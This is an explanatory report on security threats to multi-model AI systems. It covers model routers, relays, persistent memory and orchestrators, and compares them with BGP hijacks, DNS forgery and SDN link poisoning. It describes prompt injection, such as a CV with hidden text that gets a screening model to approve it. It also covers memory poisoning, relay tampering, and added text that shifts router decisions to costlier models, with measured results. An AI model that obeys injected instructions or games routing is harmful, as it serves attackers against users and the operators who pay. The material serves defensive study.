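# Attacks on the routing and orchestration layers of multi-model AI systems

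## How multi-model systems choose models, memories and agents

A multi-model AI system uses several AI models to answer a request. Most of these are large language models, programs that continue a piece of text. Many run as agents, working in a loop in which they call tools, such as a mailbox search or a code runner, and read the results. The design is usually meant to save money, since the strongest models cost the most per request and much of the work is easy. According to Microsoft's *Model router in Foundry Models*, a single agent task can call a model dozens of times, often just to choose the next tool or summarise the last one's output.

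A system with several models needs some part to decide where each piece of work goes. Network engineers call that part the control plane, and the part that carries the content the data plane. *Rerouting LLM Routers* (Shafran, Schuster and colleagues, 2025) applied the term "control plane" to software that coordinates language models, and others have adopted it. *Beyond Task Success* (2026), for instance, describes orchestration as the "execution-time control plane", where routing, memory, tool permissions and approvals come together. The four relevant components are a model router, which picks the model; a relay, which carries the request to the company that runs it; persistent memory, which supplies notes from earlier work; and an orchestrator, which divides the task among agents. A product may have only two or three of them.

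### The model router

A model router receives a query and passes it on, normally unchanged, to one of several models. The simplest design has two models, one strong and expensive, the other weaker and cheaper. In Shafran and colleagues' formulation, a scoring function S estimates the difficulty of a query x. If S(x) is below a threshold τ, the query goes to the weak model; otherwise it goes to the strong one. The operator controls spending by running typical queries, checking what share goes to each model, and setting τ accordingly. A cascade instead sends the query to the cheapest model first, then to increasingly expensive ones until a classifier accepts an answer.

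Commercial routers consider more than a single question when they choose a model. Microsoft's router chooses among more than 40 models. It first discards those that cannot serve the request, for example because they do not accept images. It then ranks the rest based on the system message (the developer's standing instructions, placed before the conversation), the definitions of the available tools and the conversation so far. Microsoft describes the router as a small trained model, but not a language model. Customers can choose a cost, quality or balanced mode. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Auto Router to AI Gateway* (2026) reports that Cloudflare's Auto Router scores each request on complexity, ambiguity, stakes and context dependence. On Cloudflare's own benchmark, its success rate was ten points lower than Claude Opus 5.5's, at a third of the cost.

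Only the customer can change the mode setting, but anyone who contributes text can affect the score, because the score is calculated from the text.

### The relay

After the router has picked a model, the request still has to reach the company that runs it. Many applications send it through a relay, an intermediary service that offers one address and one bill for many providers. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists lower prices, convenient payment and access to models unavailable in a customer's region among the reasons for using one. The research literature often calls such a service an "API router", a term easily confused with "model router". *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a relay's job, brokering each request to an account with a provider, from the job of choosing which model should answer.

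The relay receives the name of the requested model along with the messages, instructions, tool permissions and settings. It checks the customer's credential, selects one of its own provider accounts, attaches that account's key and forwards the request. Then it streams the answer back and records how many tokens the exchange used (tokens are the word fragments by which providers bill).

A relay can read the whole exchange between customer and provider, because the customer's encrypted connection ends at the relay, which opens a second one to the provider. Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) observe in *Your Agent Is Mine* that no provider offers a cryptographic check that the response reaching the customer is the one the model produced. Some alterations are part of ordinary service, such as converting between formats, answering from a cache or falling back to another model with the customer's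 consent. But the customer usually cannot inspect what the relay sent on, and when a request passes through several relays, the customer may be unable to tell from a faulty response which one caused the fault.

A relay can also override the router's choice. Microsoft advises customers to log the field in each response that names the model used. But when requests pass through a relay, its operator controls that field, so Wu and colleagues treat neither the returned model name nor the invoice as sufficient evidence of what the customer got.

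### Persistent memory

Persistent memory is a store that an agent writes to during one task and reads from in later ones. *Agent Memory* (Omri, Gan and colleagues, 2026) divides how it works into seven stages. The system takes in raw material (conversation, tool calls, documents, records of past runs), turns it into records, stores them, retrieves those relevant to the current query, places them in the prompt, generates an answer, and maintains the store by merging, correcting or deleting entries. The paper describes maintenance as weak or absent in many current systems, where entries accumulate.

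*Hidden in Memory* (2026) formalizes how memory is written and read. A user's input U consists of a question q and any attached or linked material d. After the session, the memory M becomes M′ = M ∪ W(U, M), where W is the mechanism that writes new entries. In a later session, the answer to a new input U′ is G(U′, R(U′, M′)), where R retrieves entries and G generates the text. Because d is part of U, whoever wrote it can influence what W writes and, through M′, the answers to questions asked in later sessions.

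How a system retrieves memories determines how many of the agent's decisions a stored entry can influence. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026) compares several types of memory store. In one, the agent keeps a list of facts about the user, and the software puts the entire list into the system message at every turn, so every entry is present whenever the agent makes a decision. Another splits past conversations into 512-character pieces and gives the agent only the eight that best match the current message.

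Ordinary files can serve as memory too. Coding agents load instruction files from a project's folder before they start work. *Memorix* (2026) points out that they also reread patches, intermediate results and tool outputs from earlier runs, some of which are stored in shared locations.

### The orchestrator

An orchestrator receives the user's goal and decides which agent does what, in what order, and when to stop. In *E³-Orch* (2026), for example, each agent has a profile that lists its capabilities, cost and tools. The orchestrator sets an intermediate goal, splits it into subtasks, works out how they depend on each other, and assigns each one to an agent. It then merges the results and either begins another round or gives the final answer.

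These choices can rest on little information. In *SAGE* (2026), the orchestrator splits a task using only the names of agents and their actions. Microsoft tells plugin developers for its office assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, to describe their plugins in detail, because the orchestrator uses the descriptions to match a user's prompt to a plugin. The developers who benefit when a plugin is chosen therefore write the text used to choose it. Copilot administrators can also define rules that send matching prompts, such as those about workplace policy, to an agent of their choice.

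Some systems leave the orchestrator little to decide. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, describe a "round robin" in which agents take turns in a fixed order. In more adaptive designs, a central orchestrator picks the next agent at every step based on what the previous agents returned. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes an orchestrator that can also create new agents, reroute work by its own reasoning and act on agents' requests for permissions. This flexibility lets a system recover from failures its designers didn't foresee, but it also means that one agent's output changes what the others do.

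### Why language models blur control and content

Telephone engineers faced a version of this problem in the 1960s. AT&T's switches took commands over the same line that carried callers' voices, so anyone who played a 2,600-hertz tone into a pay phone could call for free. Changing the tones or trying to keep them secret could not remove the weakness while voices and commands shared a line. Signaling System 7, a 1980s standard, fixed it by moving the commands to a channel callers could not reach, as Bruce Schneier recounts in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024).

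A language model is built to take all its input through one channel. *Agentic AI and Security* describes a conversation with a model as a single growing document in which the user adds some text, the model adds whatever fits next, and so on. That document also holds the developer's instructions, retrieved memories and any web page the agent opens. Labels mark which role each passage belongs to, but they do not force the model to treat it accordingly. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) tested this by placing the same passages of ordinary web text under each of five role labels and measuring which role the model internally assigned to them. When a passage's label and style pointed to different roles, style dominated, and the passage gained the privileges of the role it resembled.

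Prompt injection exploits this weakness. An attacker places text in content that a model reads, so that the model treats it as an instruction. This is usually called indirect prompt injection when the attacker has no access to the system and plants the text in something the system will process later. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides text in a CV that gets a recruiter's screening model to approve it. Databases had a similar flaw, SQL injection, which developers fixed by sending the user's data separately from the command. David C doubts that language models will ever get an equally complete fix, because inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'".

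This problem affects the four components to different degrees. A relay can pick a provider account without reading the message, as the one built by Xie and colleagues does. A router has to read the query to judge its difficulty, so even a scoring function that follows no instructions gives a different score when the words change. Memory delays the effect, since a passage stored as content today may guide a decision next month. An orchestrator that is itself a language model is the most affected, because its plan and the text from every other source are in the same document.

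### Four positions for an attacker

A user writes to the system directly and may want to steer it. Shafran and colleagues consider an application that charges a flat price per query, lower than the price of the strong model, and profits by sending most queries to the weak model. A user who can force the application to use the strong model pays less than that model's price.

An attacker who writes a web page or document has no account and never addresses the system directly. Triedman and colleagues assume in this case that all the agents are honest and that the user is the victim. The attacker controls only material that an agent may open, such as a forum post, an email attachment or an image.

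An attacker who operates a relay can read the request and rewrite the response directly, so they don't need cleverly worded input. This works even if the model and its provider behave correctly.

A malicious supplier of agents or tools acts earlier, when the developer builds the system or installs a component. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) classes such attacks as persistent, because they last as long as the component stays in place. The supplier writes the component's code and usually its description. Even a tool from an honest supplier can add potential attackers. If it fetches web pages, for example, anyone who wrote one of those pages could attack the system through it.

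### One request through an office assistant

Suppose an engineering firm runs an office assistant with all four components. The purchasing manager asks the assistant to compare three pump quotes that arrived by email this week and draft a reply to the best one.

The assistant first checks its memory and finds a note from March that the manager wants delivery within ten days. The note may record something the manager said, or it may come from a sales brochure, since the assistant also writes notes when it summarises attachments. Nobody can tell which unless the memory store records each note's source.

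Next, the orchestrator plans to find the emails, extract prices and terms, compare them, and draft the reply. For the extraction, it picks a document-reading agent that the firm bought from an outside vendor. It bases this choice on the agent's description, which the vendor wrote.

Every step needs a model, so the router runs several times. On the first call it reads the firm's system message, the tool definitions, the note from memory and the manager's request. By the comparison step, the conversation also contains the quotes. If the router reads the whole conversation, as Microsoft's does, three pump companies have written part of the text it scores, even though nobody has tampered with the router.

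The relay forwards each call to a provider and returns the response. Some responses are prose for the manager to read, and others name the next tool, which the assistant then runs.

Then one of the quotes fails to open. The reading agent reports the failure, and the orchestrator must choose whether to try again, call another agent or carry on with two quotes. A status report like this affects what the orchestrator does next, though it isn't part of the result, and some of its wording may come from the file.

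Finally, the assistant saves the draft and stores a note on the winning company's terms. It does not send the reply, because the firm's administrator has set a rule that nothing leaves the firm until the manager clicks a button. Ordinary software enforces this rule.

An inventory of this system lists each point where it makes a choice, the information that choice depends on, and everyone who can write that information. The list of writers takes the most care. A memory store or a reading agent passes on text that others wrote, so naming only the store or the agent is not enough. The entry has to name whoever first wrote the text and anyone who could have changed it on the way.

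| Decision | What it rests on | Who can write that |
|---|---|---|
| Which memories to use | The request and the stored notes | The manager; authors of documents the assistant read earlier; the relay operator, through responses that the assistant stored |
| How to split the task, and which agent gets each part | The request, the retrieved notes, the agents' descriptions and the model's response | All of the above, and the agents' vendors |
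| Which model takes a call | The firm's chosen mode, the system message, tool definitions and the conversation so far | The firm, the manager and tool vendors; whoever shaped the retrieved notes; later also the pump companies and the relay operator |
| Which provider account, and in practice which model, serves the call | The request and the relay's own settings | The relay operator has the last word |
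| What to do after a failed step | The agent's report and the model's response to it | The agent's vendor, the author of the file, the relay operator |
| What to remember | The conversation, the attachments and the model's summary | The manager, the pump companies, the agent's vendor, the relay operator |
| Whether to send the reply | The administrator's rule and the manager's click | The administrator and the manager |

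The relay operator appears in every row except the last, which is also the only row with no outsider. Even there, the manager who clicks is judging a draft that outsiders helped to shape. A real inventory will be longer. The worked example in *A Reference Architecture for Integrating Agentic AI into Enterprise Software* (2026) needs 27 exchanges between components to answer one question.

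## How computer networks were misled by false control information, and what they did about it

Telephone exchanges, the internet and company networks decide where to send traffic, often using reports from machines that someone else runs. Attackers, and sometimes careless engineers, have supplied false reports since the 1960s. The equipment that accepted them was mostly working as designed, but its designers had assumed that outsiders could not produce a certain sound or guess a certain number, and this stopped being true.

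### Tones on the telephone line

AT&T's designers expected only the company's own equipment to make the 2,600-hertz tone. John Draper, a phone hacker, noticed that a toy whistle from a cereal box made it too. Schneier recounts that other people faked the sound of coins dropping into a pay phone, or the tones of repair equipment.

Signaling System 7 kept callers off the command channel but gave the equipment there no good way to check commands. Daily Security Review's *SS7 Alarm* describes attackers with access to the channel tracking phone users. A separate channel limits the possible attackers to those who can get onto it.

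### How a smaller address block took YouTube's traffic

NSRC's *IPv4 R&E Routing Table Report* (2026) counts about 79,000 separately run networks on the internet. They use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to tell each other which addresses they can reach. A network announces a block of addresses to its neighbours. Each neighbour that accepts the announcement can add its own identifying number to the announcement's path and pass the announcement on. Internet routers, which are unrelated to model routers, forward traffic according to the announcements they have accepted.

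An address in IPv4, the older and still common format, has 32 bits. Engineers write a block of addresses as its first address followed by the number of leading bits that all its members share. In 2008 YouTube announced the block 208.65.152.0/22. Its first 22 bits were fixed and the other 10 could vary, so it held 2¹⁰ = 1,024 addresses, from 208.65.152.0 to 208.65.155.255. A /24 block leaves 8 bits free and holds 256 addresses.

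When two announced address blocks contain a packet's destination, an internet router follows the route for the smaller block, regardless of who announced it. This rule, called longest-prefix match, lets an organisation send part of its traffic a different way without disturbing the rest.

In February 2008 the government of Pakistan ordered the country's internet providers to block YouTube. The obvious method was an access list that drops traffic to YouTube's addresses, according to *A Pakistani ISP "Hijacks" Youtube* (2008), but Pakistan Telecom instead diverted the addresses inside its own network. At first this affected only Pakistan (Brown, Underwood and Zmijewski, *YouTube Hijacked*, 2008). On 24 February the diversion leaked outside that network as a BGP announcement. *YouTube Hijacking*, a case study by RIPE NCC, one of the five regional registries that hand out internet addresses,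 reconstructs what followed.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Addresses in the block | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 18:47 | YouTube announces 208.65.152.0/22 | 1,024 | Traffic reaches YouTube |
| 18:47 | Pakistan Telecom announces 208.65.153.0/24 | 256 | The smaller block wins and traffic goes to Pakistan |
| 20:07 | YouTube announces the same /24 | 256 | The sizes tie, other rules such as shortest path decide, and Pakistan keeps some of the traffic |
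| 20:18 | YouTube announces the two halves of the /24 as /25s | 128 each | YouTube wins wherever these announcements arrive |
| 21:01 | Pakistan Telecom's upstream provider withdraws the false route | – | The diversion ends |

All three addresses behind youtube.com lay inside the /24. The false route finished spreading in about two minutes, and YouTube took 80 minutes to respond. YouTube's /25 routes only partly fixed the problem because few networks received them. Of the networks that feed data to RIPE NCC, 105 received the /24 and 21 received a /25.

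The upstream provider, PCCW Global, could have stopped this by checking whether its customer had a right to the address block. CircleID's *Pakistan Hijacks YouTube* traces the failure to BGP's transitive trust, in which each network relies on its neighbours to have checked the routes they pass on.

### Checking who may announce a block

The main remedy is the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI). The holder of an address block publishes a signed record, a Route Origin Authorization, that names the network allowed to announce the block and the smallest piece it may announce. Other networks run software that fetches and verifies these records, and they base their routing decisions on the results, as *A first look at common RPKI publication practices* (2025) explains. NIST's *Validation Results of Unique IPv4 Prefix/Origin Pairs using Global RPKI* classes an announcement as "valid" if it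 matches a record, "invalid" if records cover the block but none matches, and "not found" if no record covers it.

If YouTube had published a record in 2008 that authorized only its own network to announce its /22, and nothing smaller, Pakistan Telecom's /24 would have failed the check because it came from the wrong network and was too small. YouTube's emergency announcements, which were also smaller than a /22, would have failed too until it published new records. A looser size limit would have let them through, but an attacker could then have announced a /24 within the block that YouTube was not announcing, falsely named YouTube's network as its origin, and passed the check. Servillo, Spadaccino and colleagues (2026) warn in *Beyond origin validation*, a summary of their survey of routing security, that permissive limits widen the attack surface for this reason.

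Publication of these records has grown quickly. Madory and Snijders (2024), in *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone*, reported that records covered most IPv4 routes for the first time on 1 May 2024. IPinfo, a company that sells data about internet addresses, reported in *RPKI Now Protects 70% of Internet Routes* (2026) that the valid share of all announced blocks rose from 54.0% in September 2025 to 70.3% a year later. Much of the increase came from China, where the share of IPv4 addresses in valid routes rose from 3.7% to 83.0%. NSRC's count for 10 August 2026 is similar, with valid records for 730,545 of 1,063,097 IPv4 blocks, or 69%.

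A record offers protection only when other networks reject announcements that contradict it, and this checking is much less common than publishing records. Servillo and colleagues cite a study of more than 28,000 networks in which 36.2% did no origin checking and only 12.3% had full protection. According to *Routing security in APAC* (2026), from APNIC, the registry for Asia and the Pacific, checking lags behind because publishing a record carries little risk, whereas a network that starts to filter may cut off its own customers' legitimate traffic.

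Even so, false announcements no longer travel far. IPinfo counted how many of the internet's public observation points saw each block. The typical valid block reached 596 of them, the typical block with no record 595, and the typical invalid block two. Invalid blocks probably spread so little because the networks that filter include large ones in the middle of the internet, which shield the networks behind them. The comparison may somewhat overstate RPKI's effect, since some invalid announcements could be for very small blocks, which spread poorly even in 2008.

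### Genuine networks and wrong paths

Origin validation checks only where a route starts. A route leak happens further along, when a genuine network passes on a route it should have kept to itself. Typically, a company buys internet access from two providers and, through a configuration mistake, passes routes it learned from one to the other. The second provider may then send other people's traffic through the company's connection. That traffic slows down or gets lost, and the company could read it. The leaked route passes the RPKI check because the address block and its origin are correct. A forged route also passes if the attacker claims a direct link to the true origin.

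BGPsec deals with forgery by having each network sign the announcement together with the number of the neighbour it is sending it to, so nobody can later remove a network from the path or insert one. It does not stop leaks, because the path in a leaked announcement is accurate. It also needs nearly every network to take part, because a single network on the path that does not use BGPsec strips out the signatures. Servillo and colleagues describe the protocol as "essentially undeployed".

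Autonomous System Provider Authorization (ASPA) requires less of a network, which only has to publish one signed list of its providers. Anyone can then compare a path with the published lists. *BGP AS_PATH Verification Based on Autonomous System Provider Authorization (ASPA) Objects* (Azimov, Bogomazov and colleagues, 2026) sets out the method. A legitimate path goes up from customers to providers, crosses at most one link between peers, and then goes down from providers to customers. A path that goes down to a customer and then up again is a leak.

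To apply this, the checking network numbers the networks on the path from 1 (the origin) to N (its own neighbour). It counts up from the origin and stops at the first network whose published list leaves out the next one. That gives the longest possible climb, U. Counting in the same way from the other end gives the longest possible descent, D. If nobody's list rules out a step, the count is N. The path is invalid if

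U + D < N.

Otherwise the checker counts again, also stopping at any network that has published no list. If the new total is below N, the result is "unknown"; if not, the path is valid. When a route arrives from a customer or a peer, every step in its path should go from customer to provider, so the checker sets D to zero.

*ASPA at APNIC* (APNIC, 2026) gives an example of the arithmetic. Network 1 announces its block to its customer, network 2. Network 2 leaks the route to its other provider, network 3, which does no checking and passes it to its own customer, network 4. Network 4 receives a path of three networks. Network 1's list contains only network 5, so the climb stops at once and U = 1. Network 3's list contains only network 6, so D = 1. The total of 2 is less than the path length of 3, so network 4 can reject the route even though network 3 accepted it.

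If networks 2 and 3 had published nothing, no list would rule out the descent, so D would be 3 and the path could not be invalid. The second count would give 1 + 1, and the result would be "unknown". Azimov and colleagues recommend giving unknown routes the same preference as valid ones, so the leak would get through.

ASPA also detects an attacker who claims a direct link to the true origin, because the origin's list does not include the attacker. An attacker may still succeed by forging a longer path through a network that has no list, but APNIC notes that longer paths attract less traffic.

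At the end of 2024, 87 networks had published such lists, and a year later 556 had, according to APNIC's *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (2026). By 16 November 2026 there were 4,136, according to Zhang's *Seventy AS 0 ASPA objects, and the networks behind them* (2026). That is about 5% of the networks in NSRC's August count. In July APNIC still saw little actual checking. The specification is also not yet a standard. A working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) submitted it for publication on 4 November, and the responsible director asked for a revision the same day, according to the IETF's record of its progress, *BGP AS_PATH Verification Based on Autonomous System Provider Authorization (ASPA) Objects* (2026).

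Zhang warns against judging ASPA by the number of lists published. Seventy networks had declared that they have no providers. Seven of these were large carriers, each on the path to around four-fifths of all announced blocks. Another 53 did not appear in any observed path, so their declarations currently have no effect. Nine of the 15 networks that others most often name as a provider had published no list, including Hurricane Electric, which 621 networks name.

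The benefits of adoption also depend on a network's position. Servillo and colleagues cite an analysis in which adoption by well-placed networks cut the number of networks affected by leaks by up to 96%. Looking back over the past fifteen years, they conclude that several designs with stronger guarantees than anything in use today failed to spread because each network had to bear the burden of deployment while the benefit went to everybody. RPKI and ASPA spread, they argue, because a network can adopt them alone without breaking anything. How much partial adoption helps also depends on local policy. A survey of 100 operators found that partial path checking protects well if networks prefer secure routes but much less well if they prefer short ones.

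### Forged answers in the DNS

The Domain Name System (DNS) turns a name such as example.com into an address. A user's computer usually sends the name to a resolver, often run by the internet provider. The resolver queries the server responsible for the domain and caches the answer for a period that the domain's owner sets. If a forged answer gets into the cache, the resolver returns it to every customer who looks up that name until the entry expires.

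*Measures for Making DNS More Resilient against Forged Answers* (Hubert and van Mook, 2009) lists the conditions a reply must meet for a resolver to accept it. The reply must repeat the question, carry the same ID number as the query, come from the address the resolver asked, and arrive at the address and port the resolver sent the query from. A port is a number that separates the conversations on one machine. The resolver takes the first reply that meets these conditions and ignores later ones. None of the conditions proves who sent the reply, so they work only if an outsider cannot guess the right values before the real answer arrives.

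Many resolvers used to send every query from the same port, and the addresses were easy to find out. That left the ID, a 16-bit number with 65,536 possible values. Hubert and van Mook calculate the chance that a forger succeeds in one attempt as

P = (D × R × W) / (N × P₀ × I).

D is the number of identical unanswered queries, R the number of forged replies per second, W the time in seconds before the real answer arrives, N the number of servers for the domain, P₀ the number of ports in use and I the number of possible IDs.

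With one query, one server and one port, an attacker who sends 7,000 forged replies a second for a tenth of a second gets 700 guesses at 65,536 possible values, a chance of about 1.1%. By 2008, attackers could make a resolver send queries repeatedly without waiting for a cached answer to expire. At ten attempts a second, an attacker reaches an even chance of success after about 65 attempts, or within 7 seconds.

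Source-port randomisation makes the resolver pick an unpredictable port for each query. With about 64,000 ports available, the forger must guess among 65,536 × 64,000 combinations, or roughly 4.2 billion. The chance of success per attempt falls to about one in six million, and the same stream of forgeries needs around 116 hours to reach a 50% chance of success. The IESG approved the standard that requires this in December 2008 (*Protocol Action*, 2008).

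Resolvers could adopt the change without waiting for anyone else, but it only makes guessing harder, so it doesn't stop an attacker who can see the query. Hubert and van Mook add that some devices between a resolver and the internet rewrite port numbers, which can undo much of the benefit.

DNSSEC relies on digital signatures instead of values that an attacker has to guess. A domain's owner signs its records, the parent domain's operator vouches for the owner's key, and so on up to a single key for the root of the DNS. A resolver that checks this chain can detect a forged answer, whoever sent it and whatever traffic they could see. If the owner has not signed the domain, or the resolver does not check the signatures, the lookup is no safer than before. Bortzmeyer (2009), in *RFC 5452*, called DNSSEC the long-term solution but doubted that it would ever be deployed widely enough to give real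 protection.

### False links in software-defined networks

In a traditional network, each device works out its own routes. A software-defined network separates routing decisions (the control plane) from the forwarding of traffic (the data plane). A central program, the controller, keeps a map of the whole network and tells the switches where to forward traffic. *Poisoning Network Visibility in Software-Defined Networks* (Hong, Xu and colleagues, 2015) describes attackers who control only an ordinary computer attached to the network and have no access to the encrypted connection between the controller and the switches. They could still falsify the map in all eight of the major open-source controllers the paper examined.

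The controllers built their maps of the network from ordinary traffic. When a packet with a known computer's identifier arrived from a new place, the controller recorded that the computer had moved. This is convenient in a data centre, where virtual machines move often, but hardly any controller checked whether the move was real. In the researchers' test, an attacking machine used a web server's identifier, and new visitors to the server's address reached the attacker's page instead.

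A controller finds links between switches by sending a discovery packet out through one switch. When another switch reports receiving it, the controller records a link between the two. A compromised computer connected to both switches can forge a discovery packet or relay a real one between them, so that the controller records a link that does not exist. In one test, the controller then routed users' traffic through the attacker's machine, where the researchers could read it. In another, it shut down a working connection because the false link made that connection look redundant.

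Hong and colleagues considered having the controller sign its discovery packets. Signatures prevent forgery, but an attacker can still relay a genuine signed packet unchanged from one switch to another. Their own defence, TopoGuard, therefore also checks independent evidence. A discovery packet should not arrive through a switch port that has carried the kind of traffic ordinary computers send. If a computer has really moved, its old port should have reported a disconnection first, and the computer should no longer answer at its old location.

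These checks add little overhead, but they depend on assumptions about how an attacker's machine behaves. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that a machine that sends no traffic of its own could be mistaken for a cable. Later attacks got past TopoGuard.

### Four questions to put to a defence

The defences in these cases prove different things, and "authenticated" or "verified" can refer to any of them. Readers can tell the defences apart by asking whether each one proves who sent a message, that nobody altered it on the way, that the sender had authority to make the claim, or that the claim is true.

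| Defence | Who sent it? | Unaltered? | Authority? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate signalling channel | Only that the sender had access to the channel | No | No | No |
| Source-port randomisation | No, though a blind forger rarely guesses right | No | No | No |
| DNSSEC | Yes, the holder of the domain's key | Yes | Yes, through the parent domain | No |
| RPKI origin validation | No | No | Yes, for the network named as the origin | No |
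| BGPsec | Yes, for each network on the path | Yes | For the origin, with RPKI's help, but not for passing the route on | Only that the announcement took this path |
| ASPA | No | Only if the change produces an impossible path | Partly, from the published lists of providers | No |
| Signed link discovery | Yes, the controller | Yes | Yes | No |
| TopoGuard's checks on ports and moves | No | No | No | Partly, from independent evidence |

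In a route leak, a network announces a real path that it was not authorized to offer. Traffic sent that way may well arrive. Even perfect signatures would not reveal the fault, because the network uses its own identity and nobody has altered the announcement. Only checking whether the network was authorized to offer the path would catch the leak.

An attacker can make a controller believe in a link that does not exist by carrying a discovery packet from one switch to another. More signatures would not prevent this, because the controller did issue the packet, was authorized to do so, and the contents are intact. The controller needs some other way to find out how the network is wired.

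Truth is the hardest of the four to establish. According to Servillo and colleagues, all the methods for validating BGP paths, including BGPsec and ASPA, secure the announcements but do not check where packets go. A network can announce one path and send the traffic down another. The proposals to fix this are still experimental.

None of the four questions would catch failures that come from how the recipient handles a message. On 20 May 2025 a network in the Asia-Pacific region sent out a route with a corrupted optional field. Some makes of equipment discarded the field and others passed it on. Some of the devices that received it reset their connections, and within ten seconds the internet's routing system had carried more than 150,000 updates. Servillo and colleagues note that nothing RPKI is designed to check had gone wrong.

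### Schneier's argument about language models

Schneier argues that language models repeat the telephone system's mistake of sending data and commands over the same path. Developers can block each known prompt injection, but new ones can always be written, and he sees no way to block them all while data and commands share a path. CERT.at (2025), Austria's computer emergency response team, has since made the same comparison with telephone tones.

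Schneier doubts that AI models can separate commands from data as the telephone system did, because a model is useful when its input changes what it does. A telephone switch never needed to understand a conversation to connect it, so engineers lost nothing by moving the commands to a separate channel. An assistant that reads an email to find out when a meeting starts has to let the email influence what it writes in the calendar. Schneier does expect a researcher to find a way someday. In September 2025, his newsletter, Crypto-Gram, still carried an item headed "We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs".

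The argument concerns what happens inside a model, and the network cases suggest that separating instructions from content would solve only part of the problem. BGP announcements contain only control information, and they can still be false. Software-defined networks separated the control plane from the data plane, but their controllers still learned about the network from packets that any attached computer could send. A multi-model system that perfectly separated instructions from content would still have to decide which agents' reports to act on.

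Until someone finds such a barrier, Schneier expects piecemeal defences: models that resist known attacks better, filters on their input, and ordinary access controls on what a model can reach. A filter that is a language model needs protection too. He also advises engineers to use a narrower tool where one will do. A traffic camera that only has to read number plates could use a specialised vision model, because a general-purpose model might follow instructions on a sign that somebody holds up in front of it.

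## Testing and protecting the model router

An operator can set a router's threshold τ so that a chosen share ε of typical queries goes to the strong model, but the actual share stays near ε only while real traffic resembles those queries. Shafran and colleagues set a threshold using chatbot conversations, aiming to send half of queries to the strong model. When they ran school mathematics problems and multiple-choice exam questions through the same routers, about 98% went to the strong model, even with no attacker involved.

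### Control-plane integrity

An attacker can cause the same failure on purpose. Shafran and colleagues call the property that such an attack breaks control-plane integrity. They start from the operator's policy, a rule about how the system may use its models. The simplest policy caps the strong model's share. If n of q queries go to the strong model, the policy requires that

n / q ≤ ε.

A system has control-plane integrity if hostile inputs cannot make it violate the policy. The definition also covers an orchestrator that calls many models for one request, because the policy can be any rule about the sequence of calls. In a cascade, the vulnerable part is the check on the cheap model's answer, because anything that makes a good answer look doubtful sends the query to a more expensive model.

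The policy concerns only which models run. An attack can therefore succeed even if every answer is correct, and checks on answer quality would miss it.

Some attackers only want to run up the application's bill, so they can send any text. Others, like the flat-price customer described earlier, want the strong model's answers, so any changes they make to their text must leave the answer intact. Shafran and colleagues tested the second task, which is harder, and an attacker who can do it can also run up a bill.

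### Tests on four open routers

The four routers came from RouteLLM, an open-source project, and were all trained on records of which model's answer people preferred. One looks up similar past queries and checks which model did better on them. Another, based on matrix factorisation, represents queries and models as lists of numbers and combines them into a score. The other two are a small text classifier called BERT and a language model trained to rate a query's difficulty from 1 to 5.

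Shafran and colleagues calibrated each router separately for three benchmarks, aiming to send half the queries to the strong model. The test queries were 72 open-ended questions from MT-Bench, 100 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and 100 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. They then added the same text to every query, meant to raise the score without changing the question. In the white-box tests, the attacker knew the router's design and parameters. The table gives the percentage of queries that went to the strong model before and after the text was added.

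| Router | MT-Bench | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar past queries | 81 → 100 | 43 → 94 | 52 → 99 |
| Matrix factorisation | 58 → 100 | 53 → 90 | 54 → 100 |
| BERT classifier | 67 → 100 | 47 → 100 | 56 → 100 |
| Language model | 57 → 88 | 53 → 98 | 53 → 97 |

None of these queries moved the other way, from the strong model to the weak one.

In the transfer tests, the attacker knew nothing about the target router and prepared the added text on a different one. The results were less consistent. On MMLU, the added text moved between 16% and 82% of queries from the weak model to the strong one, depending on the pair of routers. Keeping a router's design secret therefore helps somewhat, but an operator can't rely on it.

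The models that answered mostly ignored the added text, though a few responses remarked on it before answering the question. When GPT-4 was the strong model, adding the text raised scores on the mathematics problems from 62–68% to 85–90%.

In *RerouteGuard*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in the internal representations of the language-model router. Its representations of altered simple queries were close to those of queries that really were complex. In training, the router had learned to associate difficulty with features that a user can add to any question.

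### What the attack cost at three commercial services

In late 2024, Shafran and colleagues also tested commercial services with the text they had prepared on the open routers. They sent the 72 MT-Bench questions to each service and got very different results.

The researchers set Unify's router to choose between GPT-4o and the much cheaper Mixtral 8x7B. It sent 49% of the unaltered questions to GPT-4o. The added text moved 79% to 91% of the remaining questions to GPT-4o and raised the bill from $0.13 to between $0.21 and $0.23, about 1.7 times as much.

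The attack worked less well on NotDiamond. Given the same two models, NotDiamond sent 82% of the unaltered questions to GPT-4o, and the attack moved only 15% to 21% of the rest there. The small number of remaining questions doesn't fully explain this. With a different strong model, NotDiamond sent 46% of the questions to the weak one, and the attack still moved only 13% to 16% of those.

OpenRouter's router normally sent 96% of the questions to Llama-3-70b and the rest to GPT-4o. Nine of the 40 additions the researchers tried sent every question to GPT-4o, which raised the bill from $0.03 to $0.25. The other 31 changed nothing. The researchers couldn't explain why only some additions worked, because OpenRouter had published too little about its router. They left out a fourth service, Martian, because it seemed to ignore the customer's list of models.

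A simple formula relates these bills to the router's decisions. If s is the share of queries that go to the strong model, then

average cost = (1 − s) × weak price + s × strong price.

At Unify, s was 0.49 before the attack. On average the attack moved 87% of the other 51%, so s rose to 0.49 + 0.51 × 0.87 ≈ 0.93. Let W be the cost of answering all 72 questions with the weak model and G the cost with the strong one. The two bills give

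0.51 × W + 0.49 × G = $0.13

0.07 × W + 0.93 × G = $0.22.

The solution is W ≈ $0.03 and G ≈ $0.23. These are estimates, because the bills are rounded to the cent and the formula assumes that the questions sent to each model are of similar length. By these estimates, the attack had almost reached its limit, since sending every question to GPT-4o would have raised the bill to only 0.23 / 0.13 ≈ 1.8 times the original.

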